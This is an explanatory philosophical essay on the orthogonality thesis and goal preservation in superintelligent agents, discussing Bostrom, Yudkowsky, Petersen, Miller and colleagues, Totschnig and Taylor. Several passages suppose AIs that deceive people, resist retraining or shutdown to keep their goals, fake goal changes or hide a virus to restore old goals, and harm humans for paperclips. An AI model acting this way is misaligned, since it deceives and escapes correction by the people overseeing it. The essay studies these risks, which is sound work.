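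Bostrom also gives three ways in which the orthogonality thesis could be true if Hume were wrong:

- An agent might have other desires strong enough to override whatever its moral beliefs motivate it to do. The fourth premise would then be false.
- An agent might become arbitrarily intelligent without acquiring any beliefs that motivate by themselves. The second premise would then be false if moral knowledge consists of such beliefs.
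- An intelligent system might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires, yet its makers could direct it towards any goal. A theory about what moral beliefs do would not apply to it.

Bostrom doesn't show that any of these three possibilities is real, but anyone who claims that all highly intelligent agents must be moral has to rule out each of them.

### What does moral internalism imply?

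According to ordinary moral internalism, someone who sincerely judges that she ought to keep a promise has some motivation to keep it. Many internalists add conditions. Michael Smith, for example, combines his Humean theory with what he calls the practicality requirement. *Belief, reason, and motivation* (Copp, 1997) describes this as the requirement that someone who believes that she is morally required to do something either has a motive to do it or is "practically irrational". Copp rejects Smith's defence of this requirement. Even if Smith is right, a superintelligence could know what it ought to do and have no motive to do it, if it were practically irrational in his sense. This irrationality might not make it any worse at planning.

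Dung grants internalists their strongest claim, that a sincere moral judgement always brings a motive, with no further conditions, but argues that this would not rule out a superintelligence without moral motivation. The claim seems to establish the third premise, since an agent that knows a moral truth presumably also judges it to be true. However, strong internalists usually accept that there could be an amoralist, such as a professor of ethics who gives excellent moral advice but feels no inclination to follow it. They deny only that the professor's statements express genuine moral judgements. They would have to describe a superintelligence that wrote brilliant papers on why killing is wrong while turning people into paperclips in the same way.

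The second and third premises must therefore use "know" in the same sense. If knowing a moral truth requires only the ability to give correct answers and explain them, a superintelligence would probably have that knowledge, but it might not care. If knowing it also requires having the right motive, any agent with moral knowledge will care by definition, but being good at answering questions is then not enough to show that a superintelligence has moral knowledge.

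Universalist moral internalism, on which understanding what is right motivates any agent, is meant to close this gap. *Meta-ethics and AI* allows that the link between judgement and motivation could be metaphysical and not just conceptual. Perhaps seeing that suffering is bad is an intellectual achievement, like understanding a difficult proof, and brings a motive with it. Dung's point about how to describe amoralists doesn't refute this version, but its defenders still need the second premise. Dung says that undermining the orthogonality thesis requires showing that certain final goals are preconditions for having or learning certain problem-solving abilities, and internalism alone doesn't show this.

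### Yudkowsky's reply about justification

According to the Alignment Forum article that Yudkowsky edited, a paperclip maximizer never computes what is justified. It considers only factual questions about which actions lead to the most paperclips, even when deciding whether to rewrite its own code. This is the article's answer to a universalist who might ask why such an intelligent agent can't see that valuing people is more justified than valuing paperclips.

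On this account, the maximizer doesn't disagree with people about morality. It can take someone apart for their atoms without judging that the person has no value, just as a chess program can sacrifice a bishop without making any moral judgement. The machine's behaviour is therefore no evidence that valuing paperclips is as justified as valuing people, and moral realists can accept Yudkowsky's description of the machine.

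The maximizer could still understand morality as a subject. To deceive people, it might learn to predict which moral arguments would persuade them. Whether an argument would persuade someone is also a factual question, in this case about human behaviour.

*Emergent morality in AI weakens the Orthogonality Thesis* argues that every agent pursuing a goal must rank its options and justify its choices, and therefore develops something like moral reasoning. But the essay concedes that this reasoning may apply only to the means of reaching a final goal, leaving the goal itself fixed. For example, a paperclip-making agent may rank steel suppliers by how many paperclips each would let it make, but this ranking gives it no reason to value people.

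Yudkowsky's description shows that an agent can be coherent without ever asking what is justified, at least if factual questions don't depend on moral ones. A universalist can reply that such an agent would have to be less capable in some other way. This would be a substantive disagreement about minds, and the universalist would need to identify the capability the agent lacks.

### Would enough reasoning reveal moral truths?

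The strongest support for the second premise is a comparison with mathematics. *Against Coercion* says that if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, there is a decent chance that humans and AI will agree about values. Defenders of a link between intelligence and morality can extend this argument. A superintelligence would know calculus and would know that no bachelor is married, although it could not learn either from a camera. If its general reasoning reaches these truths, it would be strange for that reasoning not to reach moral truths as well. Humans also inherited many desires from evolution and have rejected some of them after reflection.

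The comparison is less convincing if reasoning works mainly by removing contradictions. Believing that a triangle can have four sides leads to a contradiction, but valuing only paperclips involves no obvious one. Two agents could start with different values, remove every inconsistency and still hold different moral views, even if only one view was true. A moral realist can respond that reason does more than remove contradictions, and that a good enough mind can simply recognise that suffering is bad. That may be so, but the argument then depends on every intelligent agent having this power of recognition.

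Defenders of the necessity claim sometimes add that imagining a brilliant paperclip maximizer proves little, because people can also imagine a genius who rejects evolution, yet they would still expect a superintelligence to accept it. This is a good point about probability, but it doesn't support the necessity claim, because a genius who rejects evolution is still possible.

### Kantian arguments from agency

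Kantian arguments try to derive moral commitments from agency itself, so they don't need moral facts that exist independently of agents. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, says that perhaps the best defence of this approach is the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). Roughly, Korsgaard argues that a reflective agent can step back from any desire and ask whether it gives her a reason to act. To answer, she relies on some conception of herself, for example as a parent or a doctor. She needs such a conception because she acts for reasons, so in valuing anything she also values her own capacity to act for reasons. Korsgaard then argues that reasons are shareable by nature, which commits the agent to valuing the same capacity in others.

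The philosopher Allan Gibbard objected that there could be a thoroughly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximize suffering. This Caligula might reflect on his cruelty, endorse it and plan consistently to carry it out. He could value his own capacity to choose without valuing anyone else's, just as two chess players can each want to win without contradicting themselves. Korsgaard would say that he misunderstands what reasons are. But if his mistake doesn't make him worse at predicting and planning, he is still a highly intelligent agent with a terrible goal.

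David Enoch, another critic, asks why anyone should care about being an agent in the Kantian sense. A being could instead be a "shmagent", much like an agent but without the commitments that supposedly come with agency. A shmagent that could plan superbly would be enough for the orthogonality thesis.

An agent might also never act on what its own choices commit it to, just as a person may never infer a theorem that their beliefs imply. Manna and Nath (2021) argue in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that Kantian machines are not feasible. If they are right, we might learn little about AI from Korsgaard's argument, even if it succeeds for humans.

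### Future-Tuesday-Indifference

Parfit imagined a man who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday to argue that some preferences are irrational in themselves. Bostrom replied that the man could still be excellent at means-ends reasoning. Petersen doubts this, drawing on a version of the case by the philosopher Sharon Street. Her character Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when Tuesday comes and try to cancel, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital.

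Petersen thinks that Hortense in effect changes her final goals twice a week. Bostrom says that agents have an instrumental reason to preserve their goals, so she seems irrational even by Bostrom's standards.

Petersen has identified a real conflict in the plans of an agent who doesn't care about future Tuesdays, but consistency doesn't require the agent to remove it in any particular way. She could start caring about future Tuesdays. Or, if she could edit her own mind, she could change it on Monday so that pain on Tuesdays no longer bothered her. Street describes a similar, coherent being who still feels pain on Tuesdays but is completely calm about it.

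If Future-Tuesday-Indifference is irrational only because it makes a person inconsistent, the case gives no reason to think that wanting paperclips is irrational, since a paperclip maximizer wants the same thing every day. Parfit himself thought the preference was irrational because the day of the week makes no difference to how bad pain is. On that view, wanting paperclips might be irrational too. But this would support a necessity claim about intelligence only if being very good at planning required being rational in Parfit's sense.

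### Petersen's argument from learning goals

Petersen's main argument begins with the difficulty of specifying a goal. The goal "make paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or objects 20 nanometres long, or paperclips that nobody can use because making them has used up all the paper and people. Programmers can't settle every such question in advance, so a superintelligence would have to learn what its final goal is.

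This creates a problem that Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. To learn a goal, an agent needs a standard for telling whether it has got the goal right. If that standard is a further goal, then the further goal was its real final goal all along. If there is no standard, the agent is only changing its goal arbitrarily. Petersen's solution is for the agent to seek coherence by adjusting its beliefs, its plans and its interpretation of its goal until they fit together, with all of them open to revision.

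He then argues that seeking coherence leads an agent to consider the goals of others. An agent's plans have to fit with those of its future selves. For software that can copy and redesign itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. The agent's designers are its predecessors, so it should also take account of what they wanted, which was presumably useful paperclips. There is no sharp line between the designers' goals and everyone else's either. The agent therefore tries to reconcile the goals of all creatures, and Petersen thinks this is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

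It is doubtful that intelligence alone would lead an agent to follow its designers' intentions. An agent can know why it was built and treat that as merely a historical fact. Many people who know that natural selection favoured desires that led to more descendants still use contraception. An agent that hasn't yet settled its goal may need something to guide it, but it will consult its designers' intentions only if they have successfully built it to learn in a way that treats those intentions as relevant.

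Uncertainty about a goal does not make an agent safe either. Petersen refers to a proposed design that averages over possible utility functions, weighted by the probability that each is the right one. Suppose such an agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to "count useful paperclips" and 0.4 to "count all paperclips". A plan that makes 1,000 useful paperclips scores 1,000. A plan that kills everyone and makes a million useless ones scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1,000,000 = 400,000, so the agent prefers it.

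Petersen admits that his argument may not cover simple goals. He says we would still be in serious trouble if programmers could specify a paperclip's alloy, shape and size precisely, and that goal could drive a superintelligence. He gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical". This is his confidence that the general claim is true, not a forecast that 30% of superintelligences will be ethical. Confidence in an argument can be this low even when each step is likely to be right. For example, an argument with five independent steps, each 80% likely to be right, has about a 33% chance of being right throughout.

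### Wei Dai's objection about philosophical ability

In a comment on Armstrong's draft, Wei Dai suggested another way highly intelligent agents might come to share a goal. Perhaps an agent can't improve itself beyond a certain level without philosophical ability, by which he meant roughly the ability to solve confusing problems that are hard to formalize. Perhaps this ability also reliably leads agents to decide that some goal G is the right one to have. Every agent above that level would then have G. The suggestion requires only that good philosophers end up choosing G, whether or not G is objectively right.

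Armstrong agreed that nobody knows enough about the nature of philosophy to rule this out, but said nobody knows enough to call it likely either. He had wanted to show that convergence is very unlikely, not impossible. He also asked why the suggestion would sound any less plausible with "mathematical ability" in place of "philosophical ability".

Dai answered that choosing final goals resembles choosing a decision theory, a general rule for deciding what to do, because both are questions about what one ought to do. In his view, among the intelligences we know of, those that can improve their decision theory through philosophy are also more likely to choose their goals that way. Philosophers also dislike arbitrariness, and an ideal philosopher might conclude that every goal except seeking pleasure and avoiding pain is arbitrary.

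Another commenter asked how an agent could better achieve its existing goal by making that goal less arbitrary. Dai replied that an agent that ignored philosophical considerations wouldn't use them to improve its decision theory either, and that this might limit its power.

Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, shows what such an agent could do without philosophy. A reliable predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. An open box contains $1,000. Causal decision theory considers only what a choice will cause, so it recommends taking both boxes, since the choice can't change what is already in them. Agents that follow it usually get $1,000, while agents that take only the closed box usually get $1 million. If an agent that follows causal decision theory learns about the problem before the predictor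 makes its prediction, it can see that it would earn more by first adopting a different decision theory, so its existing goal gives it enough reason to switch.

Dai thought that an agent which improved itself in this way would still end up with an inferior theory and, for example, do badly in dealings with agents who lived before it made the change. He may be right that some improvements require philosophy. But his suggestion also requires that philosophical ability lead every agent to the same goal, which he left open. He concluded only that "very unlikely" was too strong. That conclusion concerns how confident Armstrong should be, and doesn't show that any goal is impossible for a superintelligence.

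### Must be moral, or probably moral?

Someone who rejects the four-premise argument can still expect most highly intelligent agents to be moral. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. Systems might then develop both abilities by default, but Railton doesn't claim that a superintelligence without morality is impossible.

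Suppose someone gives the argument's four premises probabilities of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, each conditional on the earlier ones being true. Their probability that all four are true is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.084. Suppose they also think that if the argument fails, a particular superintelligence still has a 0.5 chance of being moral because of how people trained it. Their overall probability that it will be moral is 0.084 + 0.916 × 0.5, or about 0.54. If they then learned of one clearly immoral superintelligence that was intelligent enough for the premises to apply, the 0.084 would fall to zero. The 0.5 might change only a little, since they already thought an immoral result was as likely as a moral one if the argument failed.

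## Does an agent keep its goals as it becomes more intelligent?

Even if a brilliant agent with a terrible goal is possible, it might not keep that goal for long. The static question is whether an agent with a given intelligence and goal can exist at one moment, and the dynamic question is whether it would keep that goal as it became more intelligent.

An agent can combine a level of intelligence with a goal without keeping both. If an engineer built a superb planner that wanted above all to be stupid, it would soon find a way to damage its own mind, and its goal would outlast its intelligence. An agent's goal can also change as it becomes a better planner.

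If an agent keeps a goal while it becomes highly intelligent, that goal must be compatible with high intelligence. But even if every agent with a particular goal dropped it while becoming more intelligent, people might still be able to build an agent that was highly intelligent and had that goal from the start. Evidence that goals change as agents become more intelligent therefore doesn't refute the possibility claim, though it matters for predicting what an agent will want later.

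### The argument for goal preservation

The Alignment Forum article edited by Yudkowsky illustrates the argument with Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone to be murdered. Someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. He knows what the pill does and expects it would lead him to commit murder, which he now thinks would be bad, so he refuses. He might be glad afterwards if he took it, but that isn't a reason to take it by the values he has when he decides.

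The general argument goes as follows:

1. An agent chooses the action whose expected results best serve its current final goal.
2. Changing that goal is one of the actions it can take.
3. If it changes the goal, its future self will work towards the new one.
4. Its future self will then usually achieve less of what the agent wants now.
5. The agent will therefore usually keep its goal.

For example, a paperclip maximizer might expect to make a million paperclips if it keeps its goal, but two million thumbtacks and only a thousand paperclips if it starts to want thumbtacks instead. Its current goal gives thumbtacks no value, so it compares only the number of paperclips and keeps its goal.

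Bostrom applies the argument only to final goals, since an intelligent agent will routinely change its instrumental goals as it learns. He considers goal preservation in one way more fundamental than survival, because a program that can copy itself exactly may have little reason to protect any one copy, as long as the others pursue the same goal.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to test how general the tendency is. He found that even if an agent's intrinsic desires are picked at random, instrumental rationality biases it towards choices that preserve them. This bias supports an evidential claim about what agents will probably do, and it allows exceptions.

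### What the argument assumes

Gandhi knows what he values, cares about the future, foresees what the pill would do and can refuse to take it. An agent that lacks even one of these may not keep its goal.

An agent that isn't sure what its goal is may change that goal while believing it is only correcting its understanding of it. For example, if it can't tell whether it wants paperclips or only useful paperclips, it may adopt the wrong goal and believe it now understands itself better.

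Whether an agent has a reason to keep its goal depends on how much it cares about the future, because the losses from changing a goal come later. One participant in a LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* imagined an agent with two possible actions. Each produces 10 paperclips now, but one also changes the agent's goal to making cakes. An agent that counts only the paperclips it makes in this step is indifferent between the actions, while one that counts paperclips over its lifetime will avoid the change. According to another comment, planning two steps ahead is normally enough to give an agent a reason to keep its goal, because a new goal could make it take a second step that is bad by the standard of the original one.

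The agent must also judge the future by the goal it has now. Another participant expressed this with two formulas. If sₜ is the state of the world at time t and Vₜ is the agent's way of valuing states at that time, the agent might maximize either of these:

E[Σₜ V₀(sₜ)] or E[Σₜ Vₜ(sₜ)]

An agent that maximizes the sum on the left judges every future state by its present values, V₀, so it has a reason to protect them. An agent that maximizes the sum on the right judges each future state by the values it will have then. If it can change its values, it should immediately choose some that are very easy to satisfy, such as wanting grass to be green.

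In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, Dennis (2020) questions the assumption about foresight. A perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality itself, so no agent can have one. An agent that would never knowingly change its goal might therefore do so by accident, for instance by rewriting its learning code to run faster. Dennis adds that an agent short of time may take the first option that seems good enough. If it accepts any plan that should yield at least 900 paperclips, it might choose one that yields 950 and alters its goal, although a safer plan would yield 1,000.

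More intelligence should make an agent better at foreseeing such accidents. But the agent then has to predict a successor more capable than itself, which may be harder than predicting one like itself.

Even an agent with perfect foresight can't protect its goals if it has no control over changes to them. Someone could hide the pill in Gandhi's food, and engineers can retrain an AI that would rather stay as it is. An agent is least able to resist such changes while it is still weak, so its goals might change many times during its early growth and become stable only later, once it is able to protect whatever goal it happens to have by then.

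### Bostrom's four exceptions

An agent that meets all these conditions may still change its goals on purpose. Bostrom lists four factors that could lead it to do so:

- **Social signalling.** Others may refuse to deal with an agent that they expect to break its promises. If they can inspect its goals, it may gain by making the keeping of its promises a final goal.
- **Other agents' preferences.** Others may care directly about what an agent wants. If its programmers will switch it off unless it comes to value their welfare, it may do more for its present goal by changing.
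- **Preferences about its own goals.** An agent might have the final goal of becoming compassionate for compassion's sake. It achieves this goal by acquiring a new one.
- **Storage costs.** Part of a goal may cost more to store than it is worth. Suppose a rule about paperclips on Mars takes up memory that could otherwise help make 50 more paperclips a year. If the rule has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mattering in any year and would then save 10,000 paperclips, it saves 10 a year on average, so the agent should delete it.

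In each case, the agent judges that changing its goal would better serve the goal it has now. The exceptions therefore conflict only with step 4 of the argument. They also make the conclusion more precise by indicating when a change is likely.

Bostrom mentions one further case in which an agent doesn't need to change its goal. The agent might believe that similar agents elsewhere tend to decide as it does, so adopting the goal of helping them would be evidence that they had adopted the goal of helping it. But it could get the same evidence by acting, each time, as if it had that goal. Social signalling is different because other agents respond to the goals they can see.

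### Promises that others can believe

Miller and colleagues develop the point about signalling by giving three conditions that they think cover most cases in which an AI would want to change its utility function. The AI must expect the change to do better by its old utility function, it must care how other agents will treat it, and those agents must be able to observe its utility function at least partly.

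In one of their examples, an AI plays a game with a person called Alice. The AI has promised to reward Alice if she helps it. Alice decides whether to help, and if she does, the AI then decides whether to reward her. The example gives no payoffs, but some invented ones show how the game works.

| Outcome | AI's payoff | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Alice helps and the AI withholds her reward | 10 | 0 |
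| Alice helps and the AI pays | 8 | 2 |
| Alice refuses | 3 | 1 |

Once Alice has helped, the AI gets 10 by withholding the reward and 8 by paying, so it will withhold. Alice can work this out, so she refuses to help, which gets her 1 instead of 0 and leaves the AI with 3. Both would have been better off if she had helped and the AI had paid.

Now suppose the AI visibly gives itself an aversion to breaking promises that is worth 3 units of utility. Withholding the reward is now worth 10 − 3 = 7, which is less than the 8 it gets by giving it. Any aversion worth more than 2 would have this effect. Alice sees that she will get 2, so she helps. Measured by its old goal, the AI gets 8 instead of 3, so that goal gave it a reason to change its goals.

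Alice doesn't have to be certain that the change is real. If she thinks it has probability q, helping is worth 2q to her, so she should help if q is above 0.5. But the AI would serve its old goal best by fooling her, which would get it 10, so she should look for evidence that is hard to fake. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI might really change its goal but hide a virus that later restores the old one. The changed AI would want to find and remove the virus, because it would no longer want its old goal back.

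A reputation for honesty could sometimes serve the same purpose. If the AI expects to play ten more games like this one, it gains 2 now by cheating Alice but could lose 5 in each later game. However, Miller and colleagues point out that a bad reputation does less harm to an AI that can change its goals. After cheating, it could give itself an aversion to breaking promises and win back people's trust, so people have less reason to rely on its reputation.

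Whether a change is worthwhile depends on the situation. In another of their examples, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves the castle alone if he knows it is strong, destroys it if he knows it is weak, and raids the surrounding fields if he isn't sure. Suppose the AI loses 100 if the castle is destroyed and 10 if the fields are raided. If everyone knows that the AI can lie, the attacker ignores what it says and raids the fields, so it loses 10. If everyone knows that it cannot lie, it will say so when the castle is strong, and the attacker will infer from its silence that the castle is weak. It then loses nothing when the castle is strong and 100 when it is weak, an average of 50. An AI that had made itself incapable of lying in order to deal with Alice would therefore do worse here than one that could still lie.

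A series of sensible changes can even reverse an agent's original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximizer that allies with a thumbtack maximizer. To win each other's trust, both adopt a goal that gives half its weight to each product. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. If war would leave 100 of each product, it scores 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100 under their shared goal. If surrender would lead to 300 thumbtacks and no paperclips, it scores 0.5 × 300 = 150, so they surrender and adopt the AI's goal.

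Both changes were improvements according to the goals the agents had at the time, but the former paperclip maximizer now works to rid the universe of paperclips. It could have prevented this by also making itself refuse, from the start, any later change that would reduce the number of paperclips. But partners may trust an AI less if its old goal still limits which changes it will make.

### Do these cases refute the orthogonality thesis?

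The pressure on an AI to change its goal depends on its environment. According to Miller and colleagues, an AI that dominates its environment faces no such pressure, while one that has to deal with a few powerful agents will probably change its goal somewhat.

Goals change most in what they call a hyper-competitive environment, where many AIs with the same technology compete for the resources they need to survive and fail to agree on limits. Suppose each AI devotes a fraction p of its utility function to influencing others, for example by being a trustworthy ally, and the rest to its original goal. An AI with a slightly higher p than its neighbours gets more resources, and one with a slightly lower p dies, so p rises towards 1 in all the survivors. The survivors might end up with nearly the same goal, although a mixture of aggressive and passive agents could persist if the aggressive ones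 do well against the passive ones but badly against each other.

Miller and colleagues acknowledge that one could treat their cases as counterexamples to goal preservation instead of to the orthogonality thesis. They treat them as counterexamples to the orthogonality thesis because an AI's decision to change its goals usually depends on its intelligence. This does count against the independence claim, since in a population of such AIs, knowing how well an agent understood game theory would help an observer predict its goals.

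These cases don't refute the possibility claim, however. Just before the AI changed, it was intelligent enough to analyse the game with Alice and still had only its original goal. An equally intelligent AI that couldn't alter itself would keep that goal and get 3. In a hyper-competitive environment it would soon die, but it would still have had both that intelligence and that goal for a while. The cases do refute the claim that intelligent agents always keep their goals, and count against the every-environment thesis.

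The AI might also be able to reassure Alice without changing its final goal. It could deposit something worth more than 2 units with a third party, who would destroy the deposit unless Alice got her reward. The AI would then gain nothing by cheating her. Agents that can make enforceable contracts therefore have less reason to rewrite their goals.

### Totschnig's objection

Miller and colleagues assume that an agent changes its goal only when the old goal recommends it. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues that an agent could also change its goal because its understanding of the world has changed. He calls the argument for goal preservation the "finality argument" and interprets it as concluding that a rational agent will never change its final goal.

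He concedes that two obvious objections are inconclusive. The first is that people sometimes change what they live for, as when a political activist decides to devote her life to her family. But defenders can reply that the activist, like most people, had no well-defined final goal to change. The second is that being willing to reconsider one's goals seems to be a sign of intelligence, but this may be true only of human intelligence.

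Totschnig himself objects that an agent's goal is not separate from its understanding of the world. He argues partly that an agent may reinterpret its goal as its concepts change, but he puts more weight on the claim that an AI with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. He thinks such an AI would know that a goal gets its force from a value it serves and is irrelevant without one, so it would adopt only goals that were valid according to the values it recognised.

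This is convincing for a goal that an agent already regards as needing support. If an AI values human welfare and makes paperclips because people need them, it should stop when people have enough. But making paperclips was then only an instrumental goal, and the argument for preservation applies to the value it served. If that value needs support from a further value, the same question arises for the further one. If it doesn't, the agent has a final goal that no other value supports, and Totschnig says a general AI would reject such a goal.

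Totschnig could answer that the AI would find its highest values in some source outside its original goal, such as objective moral facts or its own reason. But an agent might know that philosophers consider its goal groundless and still pursue it, because it has never cared whether its goals have grounds. Totschnig calls his argument incontrovertible, but he assumes that understanding what makes a goal valid will move any general AI to act accordingly, which is close to universalist moral internalism. He has described how an AI might change its final goal, but his conclusion that the fear of a paperclip-making AI is unfounded requires that every such AI would change its goal.

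In a commentary on his paper, Dennis agrees that it is hard to imagine a superintelligence rigid enough to keep a fixed notion of a paperclip, but doubts that this proves none could exist. She also describes an agent whose top-level goal is to serve humanity and whose lower-level goal is to make paperclips. When it decides there are enough paperclips, it chooses a new lower-level goal. Many observers would think it had freely changed its purpose, although its final goal had stayed the same.

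### The timing objection

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that an agent can abandon its goal without violating means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end. They distinguish this from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. The argument for goal preservation relies on means-rationality, but they claim that an agent that abandons its goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has.

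A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* simplified one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. She paints all day but doesn't press the button, and on the second day she leaves the wall unfinished. On the paper's view, she was never irrational, because she worked towards her goal on the first day and no longer had it on the second.

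The critic replied that Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and knew she wouldn't get one without pressing it. The paper answers that the goal itself is a special kind of means, because once Marian has lost it, not getting a blue wall is no longer a failure to achieve one of her goals. But failing to take the means is different from failing to achieve the end. Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rationality, instrumental* (2012) says that we are instrumentally irrational when we fail to take necessary and effective means to our ends. Someone who decides to give up smoking and then buys a year's supply of cigarettes is irrational when she buys them, before she has smoked any.

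Southan and colleagues have a better defence if instrumental rationality requires only that people either take the means to their ends or give up those ends. Marian meets this requirement by letting her goal lapse. The disagreement is then about whether someone who still has an end may treat giving it up as just as good as pursuing it.

Even if instrumental rationality permits Marian to abandon her goal, that doesn't make an agent that maximizes expected utility less likely to keep its goals. If a blue wall is worth 1 to Marian and an unfinished one is worth 0, and she ranks her options by these numbers, she will press the button whether or not it would be irrational to refuse. In the discussion, Southan accepted that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it. He said that the paper was not predicting what agents will do, only denying that instrumental rationality forbids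 them to abandon their goals.

The objection matters more for agents that don't rank their options in this way. Southan suggested that an agent could pursue a goal for its own sake while it has that goal, yet not object to losing it. Some participants doubted that this would count as a goal. One compared it to telling your boss that you have the goal of finishing a report when you have no desire to finish it. But if such agents are possible, even a highly intelligent agent need not protect its final goals.

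Another participant still expected people to build AI systems that protect their goals, because humans roughly do this, current systems seem to do it a bit, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. Southan found this plausible, but pointed out that the prediction depends on what future AI will be like and not on instrumental rationality alone.

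## Are some goals easier to combine with high intelligence than others?

A highly intelligent paperclip maximizer might be possible but still need more code, computing power or careful engineering than an equally intelligent agent with another goal. This is consistent with the weak form of Yudkowsky's orthogonality thesis but not the strong form. According to the strong form, some goals are harder to achieve than others, as curing every disease is harder than making paperclips, but there is no further difficulty in pursuing them.

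Some readers take the orthogonality thesis to be about how thinking affects an agent's values. Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, treats it as a rigorous version of the view that thinking more will not incline minds towards certain values. Bostrom's and Armstrong's theses don't imply that view, because they are only about which agents can exist. Many of Taylor's arguments for obliqueness are about the effects of thinking, so they count more against strong orthogonality than against the weak form.

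### Program length

Taylor makes "no extra difficulty" more precise by measuring the length of computer programs. On her reading, strong orthogonality implies that:

L(i, g) ≈ L(i) + L(g) + c

L(i, g) is the length in bits of the shortest program for an agent with intelligence i and goal g. L(i) is the length of the shortest program for the intelligence alone, L(g) is the length of the shortest specification of the goal, and c is a constant, which could cover the code that joins the two. If a planner takes 1,000,000 bits, "make paperclips" takes 5,000 and the joining code takes 100, then the paperclip maximizer takes 1,005,100 bits, and so does an agent with any other 5,000-bit goal. The formula is informative only if c is small. The planner and the goal can't share more bits than the planner contains, so if c were as large as the planner, the formula could hold no matter how much they shared.

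If the goal and the planner share parts, the formula fails. Suppose the goal is to find simple laws that predict observations, and the planner already contains 4,000 of the 5,000 bits needed to specify it. The whole agent then takes only 1,001,100 bits. Taylor's own example is a mind that understands the world by finding analogies between it and abstract algebraic structures. Goals about those structures would need little extra code, while a goal about paperclips might need a lot.

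Sharing lets some agents be specified in fewer bits than the formula predicts, but it doesn't make any agent need more. If the planner accepts any goal in a standard format, a paperclip maximizer needs at most 1,005,100 bits, however few the alternatives need. Taylor still counts sharing as a violation of strong orthogonality, because it makes some combinations more natural than others. A defender could reply that making one goal easier to combine with intelligence doesn't make another harder. The more important question is whether the shortest highly intelligent program would accept whatever goal it was given. It might instead have one goal built into the way it learns and plans, and an agent with a different goal would then need a longer program.

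Whether a few extra bits matter depends on where agents come from. If someone generated programs by tossing coins, each extra bit would halve a program's chance of appearing, so an agent that needed 20 more bits would be about a million times less likely. But for an engineer writing a million-bit program, 20 more bits would add very little work.

Program length also doesn't measure running time. Hutter's computable substitute for AIXI has a short program and can work for any reward, but it would take far too long to run. Strong orthogonality is supposed to cover efficiency as well as complexity, so its defenders also have to show that the computing resources an agent needs don't depend on its goal, apart from those needed to achieve that goal.

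### Limited agents and coherent preferences

The expected utility formula describes an agent whose probabilities and preferences are consistent. In a complex world, no limited agent can fully meet this standard. An agent that kept a separate probability for every combination of 300 yes-or-no facts would need 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) probabilities, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Real agents use shortcuts, and their preferences often conflict.

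Taylor argues that very intelligent agents will tend to remove these conflicts, because others could exploit them. Low intelligence is therefore awkward to combine with consistent preferences, and high intelligence with very inconsistent ones, so she concludes that strong orthogonality is false. She also doubts the weak thesis, since inconsistent preferences would limit how intelligent an agent could become.

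Taylor's first argument threatens the weak thesis only if inconsistent preferences count as a goal. A sceptic in Arbital's *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal* reports that supporters of the thesis exclude circular preferences from the space of goals. But the sceptic suspects that once an agent understands ideas such as symmetry, it will find other goals unacceptable too, so the list of exclusions might keep growing.

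Consistency also restricts the form of an agent's preferences much more than their content, so the argument is a reason to expect intelligent agents to have more consistent goals, but not any particular goals.

At low levels, intelligence does limit which goals an agent can have, because some goals are too complex for a simple mind to hold. In the comments on her post, Taylor gives the example that animals with brains too simple for social life are unlikely to have the values of social animals. This doesn't show that an agent capable of understanding a goal would have any special difficulty pursuing it.

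### Exchanging beliefs for utilities

Taylor's next argument begins with a mathematical fact about expected utility. We can change an agent's probabilities and adjust its utilities to compensate, so that it makes the same choices. In the example below, the first agent thinks two worlds are equally likely. For the second agent, we double the odds of the first world and halve every utility in that world.

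| | Utility in first world | Utility in second world | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent (probabilities 1/2 and 1/2), action a | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| First agent, action b | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Second agent (probabilities 2/3 and 1/3), action a | 2 | 1 | 5/3 |
| Second agent, action b | 1/2 | 3 | 4/3 |

Both agents choose a. The second agent's expected utilities are each two-thirds of the first agent's, so their order stays the same. In general, if w is a world and k(w) is any positive number, we can define:

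P′(w) = k(w)P(w) / Z and U′(a, w) = U(a, w) / k(w)

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. When we multiply each probability by its utility, k(w) cancels, which leaves the old expected utility divided by Z.

This works only if utility may depend on the world as well as on what the agent gets. Suppose the utilities in the first agent's rows are numbers of paperclips. The second agent then values a paperclip half as much in the first world as in the second. If we require every paperclip to be worth one unit in both worlds, we can no longer make this exchange, and we can infer something about an agent's beliefs from its choices. An agent that gives the first world probability p expects 1 + 3p paperclips on average from action a and 3 − 2p from action b, so if it prefers a, it must think that p is above 0.4.

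Taylor infers that if beliefs and utilities are interchangeable, values probably aren't independent of intelligence, because beliefs aren't. More intelligent agents tend to have more accurate beliefs. She considers this argument weaker than the one about consistency, and anticipates the reply that an agent's values might stay fixed along with one part of its beliefs while its other beliefs change.

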